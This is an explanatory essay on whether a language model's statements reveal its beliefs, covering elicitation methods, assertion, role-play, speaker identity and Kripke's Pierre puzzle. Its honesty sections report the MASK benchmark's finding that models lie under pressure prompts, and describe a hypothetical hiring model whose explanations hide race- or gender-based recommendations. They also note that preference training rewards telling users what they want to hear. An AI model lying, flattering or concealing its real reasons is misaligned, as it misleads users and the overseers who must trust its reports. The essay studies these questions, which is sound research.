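# Whether a language model's statements reveal its beliefs, whatever form they take

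## How a model produces text, and what inferring a belief from it involves

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a given text will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models that developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. When a chatbot writes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, people readily say that it "knows" or "thinks" so, and researchers who test models often do too. Whether they are right depends partly on how models behave and partly on what a belief is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), philosophers of mind use the word for roughly the attitude of taking something to be true, without implying uncertainty or active reflection. A person can believe that there is a mug on the desk without dwelling on it.

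### From a prompt to an answer

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the words "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 in their example. The software picks a token by a weighted lottery, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Once "all" is in place, "the" rises to 0.77. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities along the way:

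P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Any single answer is therefore one draw from a distribution, and a second run may bring a different one.

How much the draws vary depends on the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can usually change. As *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains, a temperature below one shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, a temperature above one flattens the distribution, and at zero the software always takes the most likely token. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a model gives Canberra 0.80, Sydney 0.15 and Melbourne 0.05 (the figures are invented, and each city counts as one token). At a temperature of 0.5 Canberra's share is about 0.96, and at 2 it is about 0.59. The share changes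 even though the network is the same, so anyone who counts answers to gauge how sure a model is has to know the temperature.

This procedure produces answers to questions because answers tend to follow questions in the text that models learn from. Jurafsky and Martin divide training into four stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and developers adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the network, when it predicts badly. The other three stages make up post-training. Instruction tuning uses examples of instructions with good responses. Preference alignment pushes the model towards responses that people, or another model, preferred. The last stage rewards correct solutions to problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics. Preference alignment matters most for inferring beliefs, because it can reward pleasing responses. Herrmann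 and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, remark that such methods make models better at telling users what they want to hear.

Some critics conclude from all this that a language model only predicts words and so cannot believe anything. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this the "redescription fallacy", the mistake of treating the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same point with evolution. Natural selection favoured reproductive success, and in the process humans came to track the truth about some things. This reply answers the quick dismissal, but it gives no positive reason to credit models with beliefs.

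Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. The model then conditions its answer on this reasoning as well as the earlier text, so the reasoning can change the answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence against reading it as a simple transcript of the model's thinking. The content and logical validity of the reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct, and some models did better after training on invalid or nonsensical reasoning. Because the reasoning is also output, inferring a belief from it requires the same checks as inferring one from the answer.

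### What an answer expresses, and how firmly

A proposition is what a sentence expresses. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra est la capitale de l'Australie" are different strings of tokens that express the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on propositions describes them as objects of belief that different people can share, and as the things that are true or false in the first place. A model's output can express a proposition in a single word, as when "True" after a quiz item expresses the proposition stated in that item.

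Belief also comes in degrees. A degree of belief, or credence, is a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) describes an unsettled debate over whether believing something is just having a high enough credence in it or is a separate attitude. Researchers who attribute credences to models mostly use one of three methods, which can give different numbers. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes all three. Researchers can ask the model how confident it is. They can ask the same question many times and count the answers, so that 95 "Canberra"s in 100 runs indicate a credence of about 0.95. Or they can present the proposition as a true-or-false item and use the probability the model gives to the token "True".

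An elicitation is any procedure for getting a model to reveal what it takes to be true. There can be many elicitations for a single proposition, and the table lists six for the proposition about Canberra.

| Form | What the model receives | Response that fits the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | "What is the capital of Australia?" | Canberra |
| True-or-false item | "Canberra is the capital of Australia. True or false?" | True |
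| Question in French | "Quelle est la capitale de l'Australie ?" | Canberra |
| Request for a probability | "How likely is it, from 0 to 1, that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" | A number close to 1 |
| Bet | An offer that wins $1 if Canberra is the capital and loses $9 if it is not | Acceptance |
| Travel-planning task | A traveller lands in Sydney and has a meeting at a ministry in the capital the next morning | A plan that includes the journey to Canberra |

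Someone who cares only about expected winnings has reason to take the bet if their degree of belief is above 0.9. The travel task never mentions Canberra or asks which city is the capital, so a model has to use the proposition to complete the task.

### The inference, step by step

Among the causal links that many philosophers treat as typical of belief, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists one from belief to speech: someone who believes a proposition will typically assert it when conditions favour sincerity. People who read beliefs off a model's output go the other way, from the statement back to the belief. That is only as safe as the case against other causes of the statement. Spelled out, the inference runs:

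1. The output is an assertion.
2. It expresses the proposition that Canberra is the capital of Australia.
3. The model would give the same answer in other forms.
4. The answer fits what the model does.
5. So the model believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

To assert something is to vouch for its truth. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a pupil reading a line aloud from a worksheet, who has to say what is printed and need not believe it. A model's output may be closer to the pupil's reading, for instance when the prompt sets up a story or a part to play. Even a straightforward answer may be a guess. Models respond as fluently to questions they cannot answer as to those they can, according to *Truth for Believable AI* (2026), which follows Kalai and colleagues in blaming benchmarks that score only accuracy and so reward a confident guess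 over "I don't know". It is also unclear whether the asserter would be the model, a character it plays, or an instance, meaning the model together with the particular text in its context window.

Even when a model's sentence is true, it may be unclear which proposition the model believes, if any. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) prints a response from a very small model, with about half a billion parameters, that begins "The capital of Australia is Canberra." The response then falsely describes Canberra as Australia's largest city, located on the northern coast, with more than three million people. The model may have a true belief about Canberra and several false ones, or it may have learned little more than which word follows "the capital of Australia is." The opening sentence alone is not enough to tell which. Context can also change what a sentence means.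 In a story set in 1910, when the federal parliament sat in Melbourne, "the capital is Melbourne" does not contradict anything the model writes about Canberra today.

A model asked for the capital of Australia might answer "Canberra" in English but "Sydney" in French, or answer "Canberra" and then reject the same claim when it appears as a true-or-false item. Millière and Buckner report that such instability counts against stable, belief-like states. They also warn that a model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the capacity being tested. Poor French, for example, could produce the wrong answer even if the model has stored the correct fact about Australia, so a mismatch alone doesn't identify the cause of the error.

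A model's conduct can conflict with its statements. It may say that Australia's capital is Canberra and then send a traveller to a ministry in Sydney. For people, bets are a cleaner test of belief, since someone who would rather have a dollar if P than a dollar if Q presumably thinks P more likely. Economists also pay people for accurate forecasts. Under the Brier score, a forecast of *x* earns 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the proposition turns out true and 1 − *x*² if it turns out false. For a person whose degree of belief is *p*, the expected payment is highest when *x* equals *p*, which gives the person a financial reason to report honestly. Herrmann and Levinstein object that a model cannot receive the money and might not care about it if it could. If so, offering a model a bet only asks it which bet it would take. Tasks that the model carries out are a better check, and models that run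 as agents, with tools and memory files, provide more of them than a chat window does.

The last step, inferring a belief from the whole pattern, raises a different kind of difficulty. Someone could accept every premise about Canberra and still deny that the model believes anything.

### Two questions and three views of belief

The inference involves two questions that are easily confused. One is whether a belief shows in every form of expression, so that all six Canberra prompts would get matching responses. The other is whether a belief must be carried by a particular kind of internal state, or medium. An internal sentence and an internal map with a mark at Canberra could produce the same six responses, so matching responses would not show which medium the system uses. And a system with exactly the medium that some theory requires might still fail the French question because it reads French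 badly. Beliefs can also show in ways other than words. Mandelbaum and Ballarini note that most theories of belief allow that infants and animals without language have beliefs.

Philosophers disagree about how much of this inference is needed to establish a belief. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as a believer would. On this view, the belief consists in giving stable answers and acting in keeping with them across a wide enough range of actual and possible situations. Assertion is only one of the relevant dispositions, so a model trained never to name capitals could still believe that Canberra is a capital. Some dispositionalists also require dispositions to conscious experience, so for them outputs alone cannot settle whether a model believes something.

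Interpretivism, also called interpretationism, holds that a system has the beliefs that the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. It relies on the same premises but considers them together. Donald Davidson, one of its founders, argued that an interpreter has to work out what a speaker means and what the speaker believes at the same time, so the interpreter cannot settle which proposition a statement expresses before asking whether the speaker believes it.

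Representationalism is the view that to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right role. On this view, the steps about outputs are not sufficient, even together. They are evidence for a further premise, that some state inside the model represents Canberra as the capital and helps to produce the responses. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, call interpretivism and the purely behavioural and cognitive versions of dispositionalism "representationally lightweight" because they don't require any particular internal structure. They also quote Eric Schwitzgebel's estimate that probably most philosophers of mind are representationalists of some form. If that estimate is right, most philosophers of mind would want evidence beyond a model's outputs before agreeing that it believes anything.

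### Honesty and conduct

Suppose a model tells a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney. If the model believes this, the statement is a mistake. If it believes the capital is Canberra, it may be lying or playing a part in a story, or the wrong answer may have been sampled by chance, and a developer would respond differently to each. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that testing for deception is hard in large part because whether an output is strategic deception depends on what the model believes, and a change of context alters a model's beliefs far more easily than a person's. Accurate confidence figures do not settle what a model believes. A model is well calibrated if, say, 80 per cent of the propositions to which it assigns 80 per cent confidence are true. But Keeling and Street point out that researchers who want honest models recognise that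 a model could achieve this by imitating a well-calibrated person.

Prediction depends on the same inference. If "Canberra" is only what the model writes after one form of question, an observer can't use that answer to predict the travel plan. If a single degree of belief lies behind many responses, an observer can estimate it from some of them and predict the rest. Smolin and Wilder (2026) devised this test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a higher-stakes case, in which an employer has a model interview job candidates, recommend whom to hire and explain its choices. The explanations could cite experience and skill when the recommendations were based on race or gender, and an employer who had only the explanations would have no good way to tell.

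## Whether an output is an assertion, and who makes it

Inferring a belief from an output starts with the premise that the output is an assertion. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is an assertion only if somebody or something is vouching for it. This raises the questions of whether a chatbot can vouch for anything and, if it can, which entity does the vouching.

### Why an assertion implies a belief

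In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence can be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it, but it is absurd for her to assert it. She could say the same about someone else, or about her own past, without absurdity. Moore argued that a person who asserts something implies that they believe or know it, so the speaker implies a belief in the first half of the sentence and denies having it in the second. If she is only reading the words aloud, the absurdity disappears, because her words indicate her beliefs only when she asserts them.

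Philosophers disagree about when a speaker may properly assert something. The belief norm permits people to assert only what they believe, and the justification norm only what they have proper grounds for. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) also lists knowledge and truth as candidate norms. The belief and justification norms usually permit the same assertions, but Zheng and colleagues describe a case where they differ. A visitor to a glass skywalk has seen the inspection results and crossed safely many times, yet she steps back and still expects the glass to give way. The justification norm permits her to say "The skywalk is safe, but I do not believe it is," while the belief norm does not. If the justification norm is correct, a proper assertion primarily indicates what evidence the speaker has, and it indicates what she believes only as far as her beliefs follow that evidence.

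### Moore's paradox as a test for models

In October 2026 Zheng and colleagues published the first test of whether language models recognise Moore's paradox. They tested 12 models, each with and without written reasoning. Eleven were open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and the other was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. They built three sentences from each of 200 propositions about everyday objects, such as "The side gate is closed". The Moorean sentence added "but I don't believe that", the coherent one "but that's okay" and the contradictory one "but it isn't". The prompt said that a speaker called Robin "sincerely made the following statement" and asked whether what Robin said made sense. Except for Haiku with reasoning, the models accepted the coherent sentence most often, the Moorean sentence less often and the contradictory one least often, which is also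 how people rank them.

A model might have memorised that strings ending in "but I don't believe that" are bad. To check this, the researchers reworded the second half of the sentence in three ways (for example, "but I don't think it is") and made two more versions with harmless material between the halves. No family of models accepted the changed versions more often than the original, though a few individual models did.

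The next test kept the same words, but the speaker read the first part aloud instead of stating it sincerely. A teacher asks pupils to read out the sentence on their worksheet and add a comment of their own. The sentence on Robin's worksheet is "The side gate is closed", and Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The table gives the average change in acceptance, in percentage points, when this classroom scene replaced the sincere statement.

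| Sentence | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean sentence, first half read from the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| Coherent sentence | +6 | +15 |
| Moorean sentence with nothing read out ("It's my turn, but I don't believe that") | −4 | +10 |

When the models used reasoning, nearly all of the rise came from the sentence being read out. Without reasoning, the classroom scene made the models somewhat more lenient about everything, so reading out accounts for 25 to 30 points of the rise. In both conditions, most of the models distinguished asserting a sentence from reading it out.

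They could have done so by working out what Robin must believe, or by recalling a rule about such sentences. Zheng and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities using the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical model in which a listener interprets a sentence by considering which situations would lead a speaker to say it. They began with four situations.

| Robin's situation | Is the Moorean sentence true? | Can Robin sensibly say it? |
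|---|---|---|
| The gate is closed; Robin has checked and believes it | No | No |
| The gate is closed; Robin has no evidence and no view | Yes | No |
| The gate is closed and Robin has seen that it is, but a feeling makes her believe it is open | Yes | Yes on the justification norm, no on the belief norm |
| The gate is open and Robin knows it; she is reading "The side gate is closed" from her notes | No | Yes |

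If all situations are equally likely beforehand, the framework gives

Speaker(sentence | situation) ∝ A(situation, sentence) / N(sentence)

Listener(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × Speaker(sentence | situation)

Here A is 1 if the norm of Robin's act lets her use the sentence in that situation and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of situations in which the sentence is literally true. Dividing by N favours informative sentences. In the fourth situation Robin may use the plain sentence, which is true in three of the four situations, or the Moorean one, which is true in two. Their weights are 1/3 and 1/2, so she says the first with probability 0.40 and the second with probability 0.60. The test comes from the second formula, by which the listener must give a probability of zero to any situation in which the speaker would never use the sentence, however likely that situation was to begin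 with.

The researchers expanded the list to twelve situations, based on the models' suggestions about why Robin might have spoken. In separate prompts, they asked each model, as speaker, how likely Robin was to say each sentence in each situation and, as listener, how likely each situation was given what Robin had said. As speakers, the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models mostly followed the belief norm. They had the nervous visitor say that the skywalk was not safe, against her own evidence, and nearly all of them ruled out the Moorean sentence for her. As listeners, many of the same models treated the Moorean sentence as something she might well have said. Without reasoning, models as listeners allowed the sentence in 2 to 34 per cent of the situations where they would not use it as speakers, depending on the model family. With reasoning, the range was 27 to 58 per cent. Three models without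 reasoning, and one with it, had no mismatches.

The models' written reasoning fits this result. Zheng and colleagues had another model sort 1,741 reasoning traces by the steps they contained. When the prompt gave no context, 70 per cent of the traces went straight to rejection from a rule, such as the name of Moore's paradox or the principle that sincere assertion implies belief, and none went from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could assert. The researchers conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, though the researchers treat the traces only as supporting evidence.

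None of this settles whether a model's own statements are assertions. The speaker in the experiment is Robin as the model imagines her, and no test had a model assert anything in its own voice. A person can know that asserting something implies believing it and still lie, and a small child can tell her parents about the zoo without knowing any such rule. Tiehen argues in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* that models cannot represent other minds and therefore cannot assert. The mismatch is more relevant to that argument, because it is some evidence that these models have a weakness of that kind. But Williams and Bayne cite research suggesting that adults, too, often converse using crude shortcuts without working out each other's beliefs, so a failure to reason about the speaker cannot by itself disqualify a model from asserting.

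### Whether chatbots assert anything

The case that chatbots make assertions starts from how they behave, and Williams and Bayne give three considerations in its favor. First, developers tune chatbots to be informative, and people keep using them because they often are, so being informative is arguably part of what the outputs are for. Second, chatbots seem to switch between stating, asking, recommending and pretending, and users treat a falsehood in a requested short story differently from one in an answer. Third, when a user challenges a claim, chatbots will defend it, explain the grounds for it and withdraw it if it turns out to be unsupported, much as people do with their own assertions.

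Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless. Most theories of meaning require a speaker to have communicative intentions, to follow conventions or to stand in the right causal relations to the things the words refer to, and Mallory argues that current chatbots meet none of these conditions. On this account, users are playing a game of make-believe in which a fictional character talks to them, and are not deluded. Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries at a character's death, and may just have wanted privacy. People can also learn facts from make-believe. A pocket calculator's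 digits have no literal meaning, but people who treat them as answers can learn sums, because the digits reliably match the results.

On this view, the first step of the inference fails for every output, including "Canberra", but that would not show that models have no beliefs. Mallory distinguishes the meaning of a chatbot's text from the content of the network's internal states, and remarks that a parrot's brain may represent things even if its speech means nothing. The text could still be evidence of a belief, as an animal's behaviour is, but an observer could no longer argue that the model had vouched for it. Williams and Bayne reply that fictionalism treats chatbots like calculators, although the two differ in substance. Mallory accepts the comparison and says that chatbots have progressed by becoming more convincing characters, as video games did in going from Pac-Man to characters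 with expressive faces. This explains why people talk to chatbots more readily than to calculators, but it does less to explain why a chatbot can give reasons for an answer and then drop the answer when the reasons fail.

According to Williams and Bayne, Reto Gubelmann objects that language models cannot yet perform speech acts because they have no intentions or interests of their own. There is some evidence against the claim that they have no intentions. Williams and Bayne cite experiments that found compact internal states corresponding to tasks, such as naming a country's capital. By altering these states, researchers could start or stop the task across a wide range of texts. In another example, a Claude model had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". An internal feature for "rabbit" became active before the model wrote the first word of the new line, and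 the line ended in "rabbit".

The part about interests is harder to answer. Butlin and Viebahn, in *AI assertion*, require that other speakers be able to sanction an asserter, which Williams and Bayne explain means that losing credibility must be bad for it. Suppose a thermometer has a button for reporting wrong readings, and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It responds to its reputation in a way, but nobody would say that it asserts the temperature or that the complaints punish it. Williams and Bayne answer that chatbots have many features of asserters that the thermometer lacks, but they do not show that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot. Inferring beliefs from statements depends on what keeps those statements in line with what the speaker takes to be true. The harm of losing credibility helps to do this in people, but only training can do it in models, and training also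 rewards answers that please.

Williams and Bayne argue that chatbots are "proto-asserters". When someone asks a toddler what she did today and she answers "zoo!", she meets some of the conditions for assertion, such as partly grasping the word and being somewhat responsive to correction, but not all of them. Chatbots meet a different mix of conditions, but they too fall between a talking clock and an adult. The strongest objection comes from the philosophers Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, who doubt that it makes sense to perform a speech act to some degree, since a person has either promised or not. The toddler example is a good answer to this objection, because it would be odd if she acquired the ability to assert overnight. But proto-assertion describes a chatbot's general capacity, while the inference to belief concerns a particular output. The same chatbot writes encyclopaedia entries,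 film scripts and advertisements, and only some of those sentences could be its own claims.

### Role play, lies and the neutral answer

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, extend that difficulty to all of a chatbot's answers, which they call "role-play all the way down". On their account, a model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France is playing a helpful and knowledgeable assistant, and there is no true voice behind the part. The model also doesn't settle on one part in advance, which they illustrate with the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, then gives up and has it reveal the object. If the chatbot generates that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers, which could not happen if it had picked one at the start. They add that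 a model could easily avoid this by writing the object down in a hidden monologue, which models that reason in writing can now do.

They also restrict their argument to base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining, and say that further training may blur the distinction between the model and its characters. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) build their reply on that concession. Later training concentrates a model on one character, the helpful assistant, and the model returns to it by default across conversations. If the assistant has stable opinions that predict what it will write, it is not obvious why those opinions should count as merely acted.

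Shanahan and colleagues explain how to tell different kinds of falsehood apart even on the role-play view. If a model is making things up, its answers to the same prompt vary widely in meaning across repeated runs. If it plays an honest character but has wrong information stored in its weights, it keeps giving the same wrong answer. A deceptive character may also be consistent within one context, but it tells different listeners different falsehoods. A model playing a crooked car dealer will deceive one buyer about the car's age and another about its mileage, depending on what each already knows, so someone can expose it by posing as both buyers.

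*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes this sort of comparison on a large scale, with 1,500 examples. Each is built around a proposition with a checkable answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement. Neutral prompts then ask about the same proposition three times, followed by two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no proposition. Another model identifies the answer each response commits to. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If they conflict, or the model doesn't know, the benchmark records "no belief". A statement made under pressure is a lie if it differs from the belief, and a belief is an error if it differs from the facts. For example, if a model is asked for Australia's capital and answers "Sydney" both neutrally and under pressure,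 it is honest but mistaken. If it answers "Canberra" neutrally and "Sydney" under pressure, it is lying, because its belief is correct and its statement contradicts it.

Among ten prominent models, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2. These figures are historical, since all ten models date from early 2025 or before and have long since had successors. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) and lower honesty scores (−0.60). Part of the second correlation may come from the scoring, because larger models passed the consistency checks more often and a model without a consistent belief cannot count as lying. Lying also requires an intent to mislead, which Ren and colleagues wrote into the scenarios but did not test for in each response. A model that drafts a false press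 statement on request resembles a ghostwriter, and it is open to dispute whether a ghostwriter asserts the text.

The best reason to count the neutral answer as the belief, even though it is as much a response to a prompt as the answer under pressure, is that the pressure prompt contains an obvious alternative cause for a false statement, and the neutral prompt was written to leave such causes out. Ren and colleagues also returned to GPT-4o after its answers under pressure, took the pressure away and asked whether what it had said was true. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6 per cent of the clear cases. This support is only partly independent, since these replies and the neutral answers both come from the helpful assistant. Some mismatches may have occurred because the model was still in character.

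Repeating the question does not expose a falsehood that training has instilled. A model trained to deny some fact to every user would deny it three times in a row, and MASK would record the denial as its belief. The neutral answer also belongs to a particular character, and whether it holds for others depends on how deeply the character has changed. Beckmann and Butlin report evidence on both sides. In one study, models playing convincing historical figures kept their internal representations of truth largely intact, which favours treating the neutral answer as the belief and what the model says in character as a performance. Fine-tuning that made models broadly malicious changed those representations more widely. In another study, the internal direction that separated true claims from false ones varied with the character the model had adopted. There is therefore good reason to treat the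 neutral answer as the model's belief when the role is superficial, but less reason when the character has changed more thoroughly.

### Which entity is the speaker

One candidate for the speaker is the company, which on the proxy account speaks through its chatbot much as a father who sends his young daughter to the shop for flour makes the request through her. Williams and Bayne object that in ordinary use nobody has composed or approved the chatbot's sentence, so it is not obvious who is asserting it. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, also rejects the proxy account, and thinks this leaves a choice between denying that chatbots speak and broadening the idea of responsibility to include them. Even where a proxy account works, as when an organisation endorses everything its system issues, the belief expressed would be the organisation's, not the model's.

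David Chalmers rejects the obvious candidate for a speaker in the machine, which is the model itself (the network with its weights). According to Beckmann and Butlin, his reasons are that the model is an abstract object, that it does not change during a conversation, and that it behaves so differently across conversations that no single set of beliefs fits it. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one server processes many conversations at once, and a single conversation may run in New York for one reply and in Texas for the next.

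The remaining candidates are tied to a conversation. One is the instance, which is the model plus its current context, regardless of which machines do the computing. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers the conversation thread, which he describes as a virtual entity bound to a conversation-based memory. He credits it with belief-like states that he calls quasi-beliefs. If a service switches models halfway through a conversation, the thread continues but a new instance begins.

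Beckmann and Butlin favour the instance over the thread because of what happens inside the network. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to predict later ones. These results can hold a plan to end a line with "rabbit" while the model writes the words before it. A different model cannot use them. It has to process the transcript from the beginning with its own weights, and might end the line with "habit". In their view, the first model's beliefs and plans do not carry over, so the conversation has had two minds in succession. This argument assumes that internal states are what matters. Someone who attributes beliefs based on behaviour alone has less reason to see a break if the second model continues in a similar way.

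The last candidate is the persona, a stable character that a model can adopt. In long conversations, some users lead chatbots to claim to be conscious, and Chalmers calls the resulting character Aura. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, moved steadily away from the pattern typical of the assistant as the model turned into Aura. When the experimenters held the activations near that pattern, Aura did not appear. In a small experiment of their own, Beckmann and Butlin moved only the stored results from the model's earlier replies part of the way back towards the assistant. They asked the model who it was ten times with this change and ten times without it. The unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the altered model always called itself a "language model".

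If personas are speakers, there could be a separate speaker for each stretch of a conversation under one persona, or a single speaker across every conversation in which a given model adopts that persona. Beckmann and Butlin defend both as serious options, along with the view that the speaker is the instance, and don't choose among them. The second option in particular requires personas to have sharp boundaries, and the evidence for such boundaries is preliminary and comes largely from fairly small models. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) adds that a way of turning a trait such as sycophancy up or down does not show where a mind's boundaries are. A person can remain the same person through a change in temperament, as the railway worker Phineas Gage did after an iron rod passed through his brain. Gage kept his memories, and a new persona likewise has access to everything earlier in the conversation.

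If a model writes "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and later "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the number of speakers depends on what we count as the speaker and on what changed between the two sentences.

| If the speaker is | New conversation, same model and persona | Same conversation, new persona | Same conversation and persona, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model (its weights) | One | One | Two |
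| The instance | Two | One | Two |
| The conversation thread | Two | One | One |
| The persona, within one instance | Two | Two | Two |
| The persona, across a model's conversations | One | Two | Two |

Where the table has "two", the outputs may be no more inconsistent than two people who disagree. Beckmann and Butlin give a case in which both outputs could be reasonable. Two users talk to Aura in separate conversations on the same model. Each user credibly describes events from after the model's training, but their descriptions are incompatible. Each conversation now contains a well-founded belief, and there is an inconsistency only if a single Aura holds both. The same holds when researchers branch one model into several reasoning paths from a common prompt, since each path adds different text and so creates a different instance.

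Anybody could explain away any inconsistency in a model's answers this way, by positing another speaker. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the interpretationist philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman therefore require that the division into speakers improve predictions without being too fine. A new persona meets this requirement if it goes on to answer dozens of other questions differently. If a model writes "Sydney" once and is otherwise unchanged, positing a second speaker fails the test, and a chance draw or an unstable answer is the likelier explanation.

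MASK's definition of lying also depends on how speakers are counted. The pressure prompt and the neutral questions are separate prompts, so on the instance and thread views, the speaker who wrote the false statement never gave the neutral answer. Calling the statement a lie therefore assumes that both speakers hold the same belief. That assumption is reasonable for widely documented facts, which both get from the same weights, but not for facts that appear in only one of the conversations. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that for one category of examples, MASK puts the facts privately into the model's instructions and asks no neutral question. In those examples, the instance that makes the false statement has also been given the facts, so the contradiction cannot be explained by a second speaker with different information.

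## From an accepted sentence to a believed proposition

In *A Puzzle About Belief*, Kripke (1979) set out the principles that take us from a sincerely asserted sentence to a believed proposition. He showed that, although this step seems too obvious to need a defence, the principles can lead to absurd results even when the speaker is honest, fluent and logical.

### Disquotation, translation and Pierre

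According to the disquotation principle, if a normal English speaker, on reflection, sincerely assents to a sentence, they believe what it expresses. Anyone who assents to "London is pretty" in this way believes that London is pretty. A normal speaker uses words with their standard meanings, reflection guards against slips, and sincerity excludes lying, irony and acting. The sentence also can't contain words like "you", whose reference changes with context, because a person who agrees with "You are wonderful" need not think that everyone who reads it is wonderful.

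Kripke also gives a stronger version, in which a speaker who is not reticent is disposed to assent to a sentence if and only if she believes what it expresses. Such a speaker's failure to assent then shows that she lacks the belief.

According to the translation principle, if a sentence is true in one language, its translation into any other language is also true. Together, the two principles allow an English speaker to report that a Frenchman who assents to "Dieu existe" believes that God exists.

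Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He hears about a famous city called Londres and decides that it is pretty. Later he moves to a shabby part of London, where he picks up English by talking to his neighbours, without ever translating between the languages. He does not realise that the city he lives in is the one he heard about in France. The puzzle then takes six steps:

1. Pierre sincerely and reflectively assents to "Londres est jolie."
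2. By the French disquotation principle, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
3. By the translation principle, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
4. Pierre sincerely and reflectively assents to "London is not pretty."
5. By the English disquotation principle, Pierre believes that London is not pretty.
6. So Pierre has contradictory beliefs.

Yet Pierre might be a leading logician who would never let a contradiction pass. Logic cannot help him, because he does not know that Londres is London. Kripke strengthens the point by changing what Pierre said in France to "If New York is pretty, so is London." Pierre now seems to believe both premises of a simple argument that New York is not pretty, but he would commit a fallacy if he drew that conclusion while thinking that "Londres" and "London" might name different cities.

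It is hard to deny that Pierre holds each of these beliefs. Before he moved, he was like any other French speaker who thought London pretty, and he has not changed his mind about anything since. As an English speaker, he is like his neighbours. If an electric shock wiped out his French and his memories of France, he would be exactly like them, and everyone would agree that he believed London was not pretty. But a shock that only destroys memories can't give him a new belief, so he must have had it already. The two-way version of disquotation adds a contradiction to our own description of Pierre. He does not assent to "London is pretty", so he does not believe that London is pretty, but by step 3 he does.

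The same problem can arise within one language. Kripke describes a man, Jones, who assents to both "Cicero was bald" and "Tully was not bald", unaware that Cicero and Tully are the same Roman. This yields a contradiction only if we also assume that swapping one name for another name of the same thing leaves the belief unchanged. Many philosophers took such cases to refute that assumption. Kripke thinks they were too quick, since Pierre's case produces the same absurdity without it. Even a single name can cause the problem. Peter hears of Paderewski the pianist and, in other company, of Paderewski the Polish prime minister. He mistakenly takes them for two men, and affirms "Paderewski had musical talent" of the pianist but denies it of the politician.

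If a person agrees that Jones is a doctor but not that he is a physician, either she doesn't understand one of the words or she isn't thinking. The disquotation principle does not apply to her until she corrects the problem. Pierre understands all his words and has thought about them, so his conflict needs a different explanation.

### One proposition or two

Followers of Gottlob Frege reply that the content of a belief depends partly on how the person thinks of the object. Ancient astronomers thought of Venus both as Hesperus, the bright body in the evening sky, and as Phosphorus, the bright body in the morning sky. They could believe something of Hesperus and deny it of Phosphorus without being irrational. On this view, Pierre thinks of London both as the famous city he heard about in France and as the place where he lives, so his two beliefs have different contents and do not conflict.

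Kripke objects that the puzzle can arise even when the descriptions match. Pierre might learn "Platon" in France and "Plato" in England, each as the name of a major Greek philosopher, and suppose that they were two people. A description that fits only one thing doesn't help either. Pierre could think of both Londres and London as the capital of England and the site of Buckingham Palace, and still keep them apart by supposing that "Angleterre" and "England" are different countries, each with its own palace. The objection is strong against anyone who equates a way of thinking with a description. A Fregean could instead say that Pierre has two mental files on London, whatever they contain. That explains his behaviour well, but when the question is whether he believes that London is pretty, it comes close to repeating that he has two names for the city.

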